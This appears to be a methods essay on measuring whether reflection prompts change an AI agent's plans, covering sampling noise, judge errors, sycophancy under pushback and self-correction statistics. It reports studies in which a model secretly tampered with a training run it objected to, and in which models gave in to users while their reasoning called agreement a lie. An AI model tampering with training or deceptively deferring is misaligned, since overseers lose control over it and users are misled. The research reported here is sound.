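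Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes the output of small models. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The model's top choice changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, and at each of these the two leading scores had been within 0.05 of each other. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing. With a coarser number format, the count rose to 320, or about 1% of positions. Small rates add up over a long reply because each changed token becomes part of the input for every later one. On school mathematics problems, 53.8% of generated solutions differed somewhere depending on the batch. Training the model to avoid near-ties reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

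Many of those differences would only affect phrasing, so an agent's *plan* should change less often. But a short pilot can easily miss the variation. In one set of tests, it disappeared when the text was 512 tokens long and returned at other lengths. Investigators who run an open-weight model themselves can eliminate it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving mode that gives repeatable results, even above temperature zero if the user fixes the random seed, but runs about 34% slower on average. Users of a commercial service usually don't have this option. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical variation above temperature zero has its largest effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, so an agent that is about equally likely to delete or archive is among the most affected.

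Setting the temperature to zero to make runs repeatable would not replace the baselines, because it shows only one of the model's possible replies. Gupta and colleagues point out that if a model gives in to the user on 20% of draws, its most likely reply is still to hold firm, so it would never give in during a test at temperature zero. They therefore drew 20 replies per question at a temperature of 0.7. Similarly, the 70/30 folder agent would announce deletion every time at temperature zero, hiding the other 30%. A request to reflect also changes the text, and that change alone could reverse a 51/49 plan, regardless of what the request says. The reversal would be repeatable but would reveal nothing about reflection. It is better to test the agent at the temperature people will use.

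Agents also vary between runs for reasons unrelated to the model. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates token sampling from changes in retrieved material, tool results, timeouts and the outside world. A fixed seed can reproduce the sampled tokens, but another job could still write to the agent's folder between two runs. The investigator should therefore save the output of each command and replay it in every condition, so that every run gets the same information.

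### Unlikely plans that happen to come up

A single transcript can also mislead because the sampled output may not be the one the model scored highest. Shkolnikov uses the term *selection misattribution* for reading such an output as the model's preference. He gave two open models an equipment log, asked yes-or-no questions that the log settled, and recorded the score of each answer before sampling one. The sampling software discarded very unlikely answers, so the false answer could appear in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, and some false answers appeared even though the model had favored the true one. When Shkolnikov had a random selector outside the model pick the answer instead, it returned the false one about 53% of the time. A reader of the transcripts could not have told which false answers the model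 had favored.

A folder agent might choose deletion 10% of the time and archiving 90% of the time. If one run draws deletion and the agent switches to archiving after reflecting, it may only have returned to the plan it was more likely to choose from the start, even though the transcript looks as if it changed its intention. A reflection step that reliably caught such unlucky draws would still make the agent safer. However, the models in Shkolnikov's guessing game kept to whatever choice sampling had put into the transcript, and a bad draw may persist in the same way.

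With an open model, the investigator can read the probabilities of "delete" and "archive" directly. This works for one-word answers but less well for plans, which an agent can phrase in many ways. A more general method is to sample many announcements from the point just before the plan and count how often each plan appears. The sample needs to be large, because even 21 identical draws are compatible with a rival plan having a probability of up to 13%.

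An agent that deletes the folder in 10% of runs destroys data in 10% of runs, whichever action it prefers, so estimating risk doesn't require knowing its preference. The preference matters when someone claims that reflection changed what the agent was inclined to do.

### Errors by the judge

Large experiments also need a rule for deciding whether two plans are the same, and they usually use another language model to judge. The choice of rule has a large effect on the measured variation. In Ning and Li's study, repeated answers from an unchanged system counted as different 74.8% of the time when they had to match word for word, but 10.9% when a model compared their meaning.

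A judge that compares meanings also makes mistakes. Suppose it labels each plan as "delete" or "archive" and gets 5% of the labels wrong at random. Two identical plans will appear to differ whenever it mislabels exactly one of them, which happens in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of pairs. The same errors occur in the control condition, so subtracting the control rate removes these false differences, but it does not restore the real changes that the judge missed. With an error rate of *e*, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (1 − 2*e*)², so at 5% a true excess of 20 points would come out at about 16.

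Errors that differ between conditions do more damage, because subtracting one condition's result from another's doesn't remove them. An agent that reflects will often mention plans it goes on to reject, and a judge may mistake a rejected plan for the chosen one. To limit this, the investigator can have the agent end every reply in every condition with one line naming its plan. The judge should see the plans without knowing which condition they came from, as in Ning and Li's study, and people should check a sample of its labels. Gupta and colleagues had four people label 48 replies and measured agreement with kappa, a score that is 0 when labelers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.70 between the judge and the people's majority label, and averaged 0.63 among the people themselves. Replies that people can't classify consistently limit how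 well any judge can do.

### How many transcripts and how many runs

The basic design is *branching*, which means continuing one saved transcript many times under different conditions. For transcript *i*, the investigator computes the share of branches that change the plan, *r*ᵢ, once after reflection and once after a re-ask, and averages the differences over *N* transcripts:

excess change rate = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ after reflection − *r*ᵢ after re-ask).

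Huang and Zhang use the same paired difference, with a control that deletes the user's pushback and keeps everything else. Each transcript serves as its own control, which cancels the large differences between transcripts, such as whether the directory listing shows a backup or the folder is called "final_results". Some transcripts will show fewer changes after reflection than after the re-ask. The investigator should keep those negative values, since setting them to zero would make noise look like an effect.

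Branches from the same transcript resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of independent observations. If *m* branches share a transcript and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the variance of an estimated rate grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten transcripts, 50 branches each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 15.7, and the 500 branches give about as much precision as 32 independent ones. Adding transcripts therefore usually reduces the variance more than adding branches.

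The interval around the result has to reflect this. A common method is the *cluster bootstrap*, which draws transcripts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, keeps all the branches of each one and recomputes the result. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) applied this method to answers that changed under pushback, resampling whole questions 2,000 times. One flip rate of 47.8% had an interval from 35.8% to 59.4%, too wide to separate it from many of the study's other rates.

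Small samples can still show that a behavior recurs. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed agents in simulated workplaces and ran each scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, an agent could tamper with a training run it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly did so 11 times out of 20. The 95% interval for its true rate in that scenario is about 34% to 74%, calculated with the Wilson method, which suits small samples.

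Ranking models is harder. In the same scenario, Claude Opus 4.8 interfered openly in 5 runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 8. The intervals for these rates are about 11% to 47% and 22% to 61%, and another 20 runs could easily reverse the order. Lynch and colleagues warn against such rankings for another reason. They developed the scenario by trying it on particular models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that the scenario suited it badly. Their intervals also leave out the judge's errors. Twenty runs without an incident don't show that a model is safe either, because a behavior with a true rate of 5% will fail to appear in 20 runs about 36% of the time.

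A single average can also hide where the changes occur. Huang and Zhang found that a user's contrary opinion moved verdicts about 40 points more on stories where the model's own draws were divided than on stories where all 21 agreed. If plans behave the same way, a test of mostly near-even cases will show far more change than one of firm plans, even with the same agent and the same request to reflect. Investigators should therefore record how divided the agent's draws were on each transcript before the request to reflect, and report results for firm and divided plans separately.

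## Prompting reflection without suggesting the answer

After measuring how much the plan varies on its own, the investigator returns to the saved transcript, where the agent has just announced that it will delete the folder, and prompts the agent to reflect. The wording of the prompt matters a great deal, because asking "Are you sure you want to delete that?" also reveals that someone has doubts.

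### Spontaneous or prompted reflection

Reasoning models often re-examine a plan without being asked. If the folder agent does this and then switches, it can't be deferring to a request to reconsider. But the investigator doesn't choose which runs contain reflection. Suppose the agent voices a doubt in 20 of 100 runs and switches in 15 of those (75%), but switches in only 4 of the other 80 (5%). The agent may have voiced the doubt in those 20 runs because it was already moving toward archiving, so the difference in rates doesn't show that reflection caused the switches.

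Prompting avoids this problem. The investigator adds a request to reflect to a random half of the branches and a plain re-ask to the other half, so any difference between the halves beyond chance must come from the request. The difference could still come from a hint in the request rather than the review that followed, so the wording needs close attention. Spontaneous reflection is still worth recording because it shows how often the agent reviews its plans in normal use.

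### Open or leading questions

The prompt "Find the mistake in your plan" presupposes a mistake, while "Is deleting the folder still your plan?" allows either answer. *Self-Reflection Outcome is Sensitive to Prompt Construction* (2024) reported that models more often conclude they were wrong when the prompt explicitly asks them to look for mistakes, and that they may then change correct answers. Most of the reflection prompts in earlier research had this bias. More conservative prompts led to higher accuracy.

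The models could have made that gain in accuracy without getting better at finding faults, since a model that is usually right will score higher if it just changes fewer answers. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 plans are flawed. After an open question, the agent changes 40% of the flawed plans and 10% of the sound ones, and a leading question raises both rates by 30 points. The agent therefore changes 8 flawed and 8 sound plans after the open question, and 14 flawed and 32 sound plans after the leading one. It catches more faults after the leading question but is no better at telling flawed plans from sound ones. An investigator who tested only flawed plans would see just the improvement from 8 to 14.

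Recent evidence on wording comes mostly from experiments in which a user objects to an answer, and in those experiments naming an alternative has the largest effect. Gupta and colleagues audited SycEval, a benchmark that raises objections either before or after the model answers and had found that early objections do more harm. But SycEval's early objections always named a different answer, while its milder late ones did not, so Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that did. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 29.3% of its correct answers when the late objection named no alternative and 59.2% when it named a wrong answer. When the wrong answer came with the question, the model gave it in 22.7% of cases. Early objections therefore did less harm to this model than late ones once both named an answer. SycEval's original order reversed in three of the five tests. Qwen3-4B, however, hardly ever gave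 up a correct multiple-choice answer under any late objection.

In the folder case, "Would it be better to archive it?" names the alternative, so a switch to archiving afterwards is little evidence of the agent's own judgment. "Could you undo this if you were wrong?" doesn't name it but comes close, since anyone looking for a reversible way to clear a folder will soon think of moving it. These prompts may be useful in a product, but in a test of whether the agent can find the fault, they give away part of the answer.

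Even an open question about whether a plan still stands gives the agent a slight hint that something is wrong, because developers don't usually ask unless something bothers them. The investigator can weaken this hint by stating in the agent's instructions that the question follows every plan, and then asking it every time. If the agent still changes its mind more often after this routine question than when simply asked for its plan again, it is less likely to be responding to a hint.

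### The same conversation or a new one

The investigator can also copy the plan into a new conversation and ask the same model to review it as somebody else's work. This removes the pressure to stay consistent with its first statement. The new conversation has to contain the same directory listing, or the reviewer will have less information than the agent had.

If the reviewer objects to the deletion, the model can recognize the fault when it reads the plan without the earlier conversation. But no intention has changed yet, because this copy of the model never stated one. Someone still has to pass the criticism back to the agent, which then receives it as outside feedback. The comparison is most useful for locating a failure. If an agent overlooks the missing backup in its own conversation but catches it in a new one, it can evidently detect the problem, so the likely obstacle is the text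 it has already written.

The investigator also has to choose whether the agent may run commands while it reflects. An agent with tools can look for a backup, and a switch after it finds none shows that it knew what to check. If its tools are off, a switch has to come from facts already in the context, as *intrinsic* self-correction requires. Developers may care more about the version with tools, since a careful person would also check before deleting anything. The investigator can test both, provided the re-ask runs have the same tools as the reflection runs.

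### Filler text

A request to reflect adds text to the conversation, and the agent usually writes more before it restates its plan. Every extra token gives the model another step of computation, so the plan could change even if the content of the reflection was useless.

A filler sentence can control for the effect of adding words to a prompt. To test the effect of asking for a concise reply, Gupta and colleagues needed an objection of the same length without that request, so they added the sentence "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening." In three tests on Qwen models, this changed the share of correct answers that the model abandoned by about one percentage point or less. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 59.5% to 70.0%. With only 38 questions, that could be chance, but the sentence also isn't quite neutral, because a user who has looked at a question again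 and still disagrees sounds more certain. A sentence about the weather would be safer, but investigators should still compare any filler with the plain re-ask before relying on it.

Controlling for what the agent writes is harder. Before the agent restates its plan, the investigator could have it write a passage as long as a typical reflection on a topic such as the server's clock settings. If the agent then switches plans as often as it does after reflecting, the content of the reflection wasn't responsible. A summary of the directory listing would be closer to the task, but the agent might notice while writing it that there is no backup, and the control would then include some of the reflection it was meant to exclude.

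Experimenters also need to confirm that the model reflects during the reflection runs. Gupta and colleagues logged reply lengths to check this. When the objection ended with a demand for a single letter, Llama's typical reply was one character long, and it gave up 80.1% of its correct answers. The figure for the filler version was 70.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the folder agent has to name its plan in one line, as recommended in the previous step, that line should follow the reflection, not replace it.

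### Restarting without reflection

Comparing reflection with a restart addresses a different objection, that a second attempt would have helped whether or not the model reviewed the first. Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025) made this comparison on competition mathematics in *Reflective Confidence*. Their system ran Qwen3-8B on each problem many times and monitored for stretches where the model's probabilities suggested low confidence. They compared three ways of handling a weak attempt.

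| Handling of a weak attempt | Final accuracy | Interrupted attempts that ended correctly | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard it | 73.3% | not applicable | 15.6 million |
| Go back one sentence and continue | 76.7% | 35.4% | 16.5 million |
| Ask the model to find and correct its error | 83.3% | 65.8% | 18.0 million |

Letting every attempt finish and combining the answers gave 70.0%. Restarting an attempt scored 3.3 points higher than discarding it, which is the gain from trying again from nearly the same place. Reflection scored a further 6.7 points higher than restarting, and this is the comparison that matters here.

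Several things besides reflection could have produced this result. The reflection prompt restated the problem and told the model to look for errors. The reflection version also used 9% more tokens than the restart, and there was no filler condition to control for the extra length. The restart was a weak comparison because it went back only one sentence. If the mistake was earlier, the model continued from the same flawed reasoning with no reason to question it. A complete restart with as many tokens as the reflection used would be a fairer test.

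The accuracy figures also rest on few problems. AIME 2025 has 30, so the three results correspond to 22, 23 and 25 correct answers. Even if reflection solved every problem that the restart solved plus two more, both extra problems would favor reflection by chance a quarter of the time. The salvage rates, 35.4% and 65.8%, are better evidence because they cover many more attempts, although all of them are on the same problems. The rates don't show how many of the interrupted attempts would have recovered if the system had left them alone. The experiment gives some reason to think that reviewing an attempt does more than retrying it, at least where a correct answer exists and the system picks out weak attempts in advance.

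In the folder example, the investigator would restart the agent from just before it announced its plan and let it write roughly as much text as the reflecting agent does. Since the restarted agent can't see its first plan, it may switch plans more often than an agent that reflects. Reflection would still have some value in that case, but a developer who only wanted better plans could get them by generating the plan again.

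### How challenge experiments work

In most research on *sycophancy*, the researcher asks a model questions, keeps the ones it answers correctly, has a user challenge those answers, and counts how often the model abandons them. The challenge may only express doubt ("I don't think that's right"), or it may name another answer, claim expertise or cite a source that doesn't exist.

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented such an experiment in a report called *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise, and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts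 at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. About eight in ten of the changed answers switched at the first sign of disagreement, before the user had claimed expertise or offered evidence.

That last figure is the most relevant to reflection prompts, since a mild objection differs little from a request to reconsider. Unstable answers will change at the first challenge of any kind, and the researchers used the later challenges only on answers that had already survived one, so the figure does not show that doubt works better than false evidence. Because they challenged only correct answers, ordinary variation would also account for some of the fall in accuracy.

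The effect of a bare objection varies widely between models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small open models on questions that each one answered correctly even after the options were swapped, which screens out lucky guesses. A bare objection changed 0.8% of answers in Gemma 2 9B, 10.7% in Mistral 7B and 38.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama, this was about as effective as a user stating a wrong opinion, which changed 32.8%. Using "are you sure?" as a reflection prompt would therefore put almost no pressure on one model and a great deal on another.

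### Twenty-five turns of disagreement

A single objection may not reveal how a model behaves with a user who keeps arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who never gives up a mistaken belief. At each turn, the simulated user reads the latest reply, picks one of 24 tactics, most of them standard fallacies, and writes a one-sentence challenge. Another model scores each reply, and the conversation ends when a reply asserts the false belief as a general truth or after 25 turns. Half of the 200 conversations started from a false factual assumption and half from a request for advice that took a stereotype for granted.

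| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | False facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include 2 to 8 conversations per model in which the model had the fact wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also did the scoring, so its own results may be biased.

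Short tests miss a lot of this behavior. But the share of conversations with at least one collapse will rise with the length of the conversation even without pressure. If a model abandoned a correct position on 2% of turns whatever the user wrote, 24 further turns would produce at least one collapse in 1 − 0.98²⁴, or 38%, of conversations. Scoring errors build up in the same way. To separate the effect of pressure from that of repetition, the folder agent test would need a control conversation of the same length in which the developer keeps returning to the plan without disagreeing.

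In 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analyzed where they could read the model's reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. Until turn 12, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly maintained that the sensors detect metal. Its reasoning at that turn described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply agreed without the note. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found the same pattern across eight turns of pressure and reports that it was the most common way to fail among models with strong reasoning. Counting changed answers can't distinguish these cases from ones in which the model was persuaded. For the folder agent, such a count couldn't show whether the reasoning found a fault in the deletion plan or still favored deletion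 while the reply announced an archive.

### When giving way is reasonable

It is possible to object that much of this isn't a defect. People often complain because something is wrong, so a complaint is evidence, and a sensible agent should take it into account. The size of the effect follows from Bayes' rule:

odds that the plan is flawed, after an objection = odds before × P(objection | flawed) / P(objection | sound).

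Suppose the agent assigns a 20% chance to its plan being flawed, and developers object to 60% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones. Out of 100 such plans, they would object to 12 of the 20 flawed ones and 8 of the 80 sound ones, so an objection raises the chance of a flaw to 60%. The agent could then reasonably drop the plan even though the developer gave no reason. In a standard challenge experiment, the user objects only to correct answers, so the objection provides no evidence of an error, but the model has no access to that information.

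Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, offer evidence for this view. They gave two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude models questions that each could answer correctly, added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right, and varied who made the claim. The models followed experts and reference works far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt said it had a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, the models tended to side with the source. Telling a model that only an independent grader, not the user, would see its reply made little difference. If the models had been agreeing to please the user, that instruction should have reduced the agreement.

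This seems to conflict with the reasoning in the traffic-light conversation, but the experiments differ enough that both findings could be right. Shapira and colleagues presented one claim about a multiple-choice question, and a model may simply treat such a claim as information. Tang and colleagues kept up the disagreement for many turns, and emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with a weakening position. The grader result also doesn't rule out a habit of agreeing, because such a habit could persist when the user isn't watching.

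Bayes' rule justifies fewer reversals than it may seem to. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong about the main cause of climate change, the objection in the example above raises that to about 6 in 1,000, which is still too low to justify a reversal. The same person repeating the same objection adds little further evidence. Shapira and colleagues also found that an unsupported claim moved models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. They conclude that models give the user's word too much weight as evidence, but they don't claim it should get none.

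A model may also rarely give way because it is stubborn. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted 27% and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Opus 5 is less sycophantic by the usual measure, but it also distinguished less between the two sources. Instructions to resist the user's opinion made models less likely to adopt suggestions from either source. Disabling a small set of internal weights that supported deference in open models also made those models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

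Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the trained model abandoned correct answers 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers about 50 points less often when given relevant evidence. Training the model both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence reduced this trade-off but did not always remove it.

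A user's preference can be a good reason for an agent to change its plan, though not its answer to a factual question. The developer owns the server and may prefer archiving for private reasons, so an agent that complies is following an instruction, which isn't sycophancy. The investigator can distinguish the two by asking the agent which plan it thinks is better as well as which one it will carry out. An agent that replies, "I still think deletion is safe, but I'll archive the folder as you prefer," has changed its plan but not its judgment.

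### Pushing equally hard on sound and flawed plans

A useful reviewer changes flawed plans and keeps sound ones, while a compliant reviewer changes either kind when pressed. The investigator therefore needs to apply the same pressure to sound and flawed plans, both with and without giving a reason.

Ma and colleagues tested only half of this design. They applied pressure without evidence to correct answers and gave evidence against wrong ones. Before any training, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and fixed 60.7% of its wrong answers when given evidence. Qwen3-8B abandoned 17.1% and fixed 53.7%. Qwen's pattern looks better. Llama's figures are roughly what one would expect from a model that goes along with whatever it last read. Applying pressure to wrong answers and giving misleading evidence against correct ones would show whether Llama was doing this.

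Gupta and colleagues objected to both correct and incorrect answers. When the objection suggested an answer, Llama 3.1 8B switched from a wrong answer to the correct one in 96.0% of cases, and from the correct answer to a wrong one in 59.2%. Qwen3-4B did so in 42.4% and 1.0% of cases, respectively. Both models therefore switched more often when the suggestion was correct, even though Llama usually gave in either way. This doesn't prove that they evaluated the suggestions, because models tend to be less certain about questions they get wrong, and any objection is more likely to change an uncertain answer.

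The folder case allows a more controlled comparison, because one line of the directory listing can determine whether the same plan is safe. In one version of the transcript, the listing includes a complete copy of the folder on a backup drive, so deleting the original is fine. In the other, there is no copy. The agent announces the deletion in the same words in both. The developer then writes either "I think deleting this folder is a mistake" or "I think deleting this folder is a mistake, because there is no other copy of it." Both objections are correct only in the version without a copy, so the merit of each changes while its wording and force stay the same.

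Suppose four agents gave the following results, after subtracting the change rate in a re-ask for each version of the transcript.

| Agent | Flawed plan, no reason | Sound plan, no reason | Flawed plan, true reason | Sound plan, false reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defers to the developer | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Finds the fault itself | 50% | 5% | 70% | 10% |
| Needs someone to point out the fault | 5% | 5% | 60% | 5% |
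| Rarely reconsiders | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |

The useful measure is *discrimination*, the excess change rate on flawed plans minus that on sound ones. Without a reason, it is 45 points for the agent that finds the fault itself and zero for the other three. With a reason, it is 60 points for that agent, 55 for the one that needs help, and still zero for the agent that defers and the agent that rarely reconsiders. Counting only changes to flawed plans would have ranked the agent that defers first.

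The agent should also hold the plan about equally firmly in both versions. Otherwise, a push could change the flawed plan more easily even if the agent never noticed the missing copy. If the agent responds to a false reason by saying that the listing shows a copy and asking the developer to confirm before it deletes anything, it has paused its plan for a good reason and should not count as having given in.

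Archiving is also the more cautious plan, and an agent might move toward caution whenever anyone raises a doubt, regardless of what the developer wants or which plan is better. Some transcripts should therefore start from a plan that is too cautious. For example, a folder already has two verified copies, and the agent announces that it will archive the folder to a drive that other jobs are about to fill. Deleting the folder would be better. An agent that drops risky plans but never wasteful ones has a preference for caution. That preference may be welcome on a server full of research data, but it would look like self-correction in any test where the safe plan was always right.

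## Scoring whether a change is a correction

To call a change a correction, the investigator has to grade both the old plan and the new one by a standard chosen in advance. Discrimination doesn't show whether the new plan is better, because an agent can replace one flawed plan with another. The folder agent might abandon its plan to delete the experiment runs and decide to delete the only copy of a database instead. Most methods for grading the plans come from experiments on problems with an answer key.

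### Right or wrong, before and after

Grading an answer before and after reflection gives four possible outcomes.

| | Right after reflection | Wrong after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | Kept | Broken |
| Wrong before | Fixed | Still wrong |

A small net change in accuracy can hide many reversals, because answers that go from wrong to right offset those that go from right to wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) counts both kinds of change for 29 open-weight models. On 1,319 school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark, OLMo-3-7B got 533 right both before and after a review, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Phi-4-reasoning-plus dropped only from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, but it fixed 27 answers and broke 31.

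Two rates describe the review better than net accuracy does. The *fix rate* is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the *break rate* is the share of right answers that become wrong. If *A* is the accuracy before the review, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × fix rate − *A* × break rate.

Two of Zhang's results show how much depends on *A*. In one, the 8-billion-parameter model answered the math problems, and in the other, the 70-billion-parameter model answered yes-or-no questions about a passage.

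| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 186 | 2,762 |
| Broken | 44 | 159 |
| Fixed | 381 | 122 |
| Still wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Accuracy before | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Fix rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Break rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed more than three times as large a share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose a lot because it had few right answers to lose. At the larger model's starting accuracy, correcting 35% of wrong answers is outweighed if more than 4.2% of right answers become wrong. Likewise, an agent whose plans are usually sound can lose more from occasional bad revisions than it gains from good ones. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task.

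Running a model again without reflection also produces all four outcomes. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and gets half of them right 90% of the time and the other half right 30% of the time. On a second independent draw, it fixes 15% of all its answers and breaks another 15%, so accuracy stays at 60%. But it fixes 37.5% of its wrong answers and breaks only 25% of its right ones, because most of the wrong answers are to questions on which its answers vary more between draws. The difference between the fix rate and the break rate would appear as 12.5 points of discrimination in a model that had not reflected. The investigator therefore needs a four-way table for the re-ask condition too, and has to subtract that condition's fix and break rates from those measured with reflection before computing discrimination.

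### Answers that only become readable

A scoring program has to find the final answer in a model's text, and it usually marks a missing answer as wrong. If a model reaches its length limit before answering and then gives the correct answer in a shorter second reply, the program records a correction even though the model's answer may not have changed.

In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) split the change in accuracy after revision into three parts: changes between two readable answers, gains from answers that became readable, and losses from answers that stopped being readable. They tested models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. Among the 12 combinations of model and task with a meaningful share of unreadable answers, changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes between readable answers did. Changing the prompt could turn an apparent loss from revision into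 an apparent gain.

An unreadable answer might still have been wrong, so Chen, Qu and Wang also forced a readable answer from the reasoning the models had already written. This removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total effect and the effect among readable answers. In a smaller test of two much larger models, revision seemed to add as much as 27.5 points on some tasks, but there was no net change among the answers that were readable both times. That test is weak evidence about large models, because most of its data had too many unreadable first answers to meet the study's quality threshold.

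This effect may explain part of the 25-point gain in Zhang's study. Llama 3.1 8B initially solved only 17.4% of the math problems in that study, whereas Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured 55.3% for the same model on the same benchmark. Zhang's prompts or length limits may have lowered the first score, which would have made it easier to improve on the second attempt.

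Plans can also be unclear. If the folder agent first writes that it will "clean up the old runs" and later that it will archive them, it may have clarified its plan rather than corrected it. The investigator should record "no clear plan" as a separate outcome and not count it as a flaw.

### The dispute over self-correction

Researchers have argued about self-correction since 2023, when two papers reported gains from having models criticize their own work. Self-Refine has a model repeatedly critique and revise its output. Reflexion has an agent write down what went wrong in one attempt and use those notes in the next. Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, which found that models without outside feedback often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems and sometimes made them worse.

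A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues attributed much of the conflict to differences in the feedback the models received. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that some of the reported gains depended on the answer key, and that the survey also criticized unrealistic setups and unfair comparisons. If experimenters use the key to choose which answers the model should revise, the model never revises a right answer. The "broken" cell of the four-way table is then empty by design, and revision cannot lower accuracy. In the same period, Tyen and colleagues found that models could often fix an error once told where it was, but had trouble finding it themselves.

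These results are dated because the models are several generations old. The distinction between finding a fault and fixing it is still useful for the folder agent, which may be able to archive a folder but fail to detect that the backup is missing.

### Reflection that models write unprompted

Reasoning models often keep checking after reaching an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what this achieves in eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The researchers used another model to mark each possible final answer in the reasoning, and treated the text between one and the next as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer. The share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly under 2%. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points between the first answer and the last, while the reflections took up 17% to 48% of the tokens.

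The 2% figure understates how often models correct their mistakes, because it is a share of all reflections, including those that start from a right answer. If a model's first answers are 70% correct, a net gain of 3 points reduces its errors by a tenth. The figure also leaves out any mistakes the model caught before completing its first answer.

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at the checks that two models wrote after answering math problems. DeepSeek-R1 fixed five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ fixed none and made three correct answers wrong.

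d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, searched for changes of strategy anywhere in the reasoning, such as a passage that begins with "wait" and then tries another method. They analyzed over a million pieces of reasoning, most of them from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and found such shifts in about 6.3%. On math problems, the small model was right 14% of the time when it shifted strategy and 33% of the time when it did not. GPT-4o showed a similar gap, at 34% and 66%.

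Part of this gap arises because models shift more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the small model's gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that shifting is harmful, since a model may change strategy because its attempt is already failing. Still, the result makes a "wait" in the folder agent's transcript poor evidence that its next plan will be better.

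### A review or just a second attempt

The shifts that models made on their own seldom helped, but d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that prompting a second pass did, mainly on math problems. They ran the small model on each problem, then ran it again with an added cue to reconsider. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It rose by less than half a point on crossword clues and barely changed on sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved.

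Across 320,000 pairs of attempts at the math problems, the second pass fixed 50,574 wrong answers (a fix rate of 23.3%) and broke 23,500 right ones (a break rate of 22.8%). The model was about as likely to break a right answer as to fix a wrong one, and its score rose because it had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

Chance alone can't explain the gain, because independent redraws would leave average accuracy unchanged. But the cue also told the model to think "step by step", which often improves a first attempt too. Because the only baseline is the first pass, not a plain repeat or a first attempt with the same instruction, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the review and how much from the instruction.

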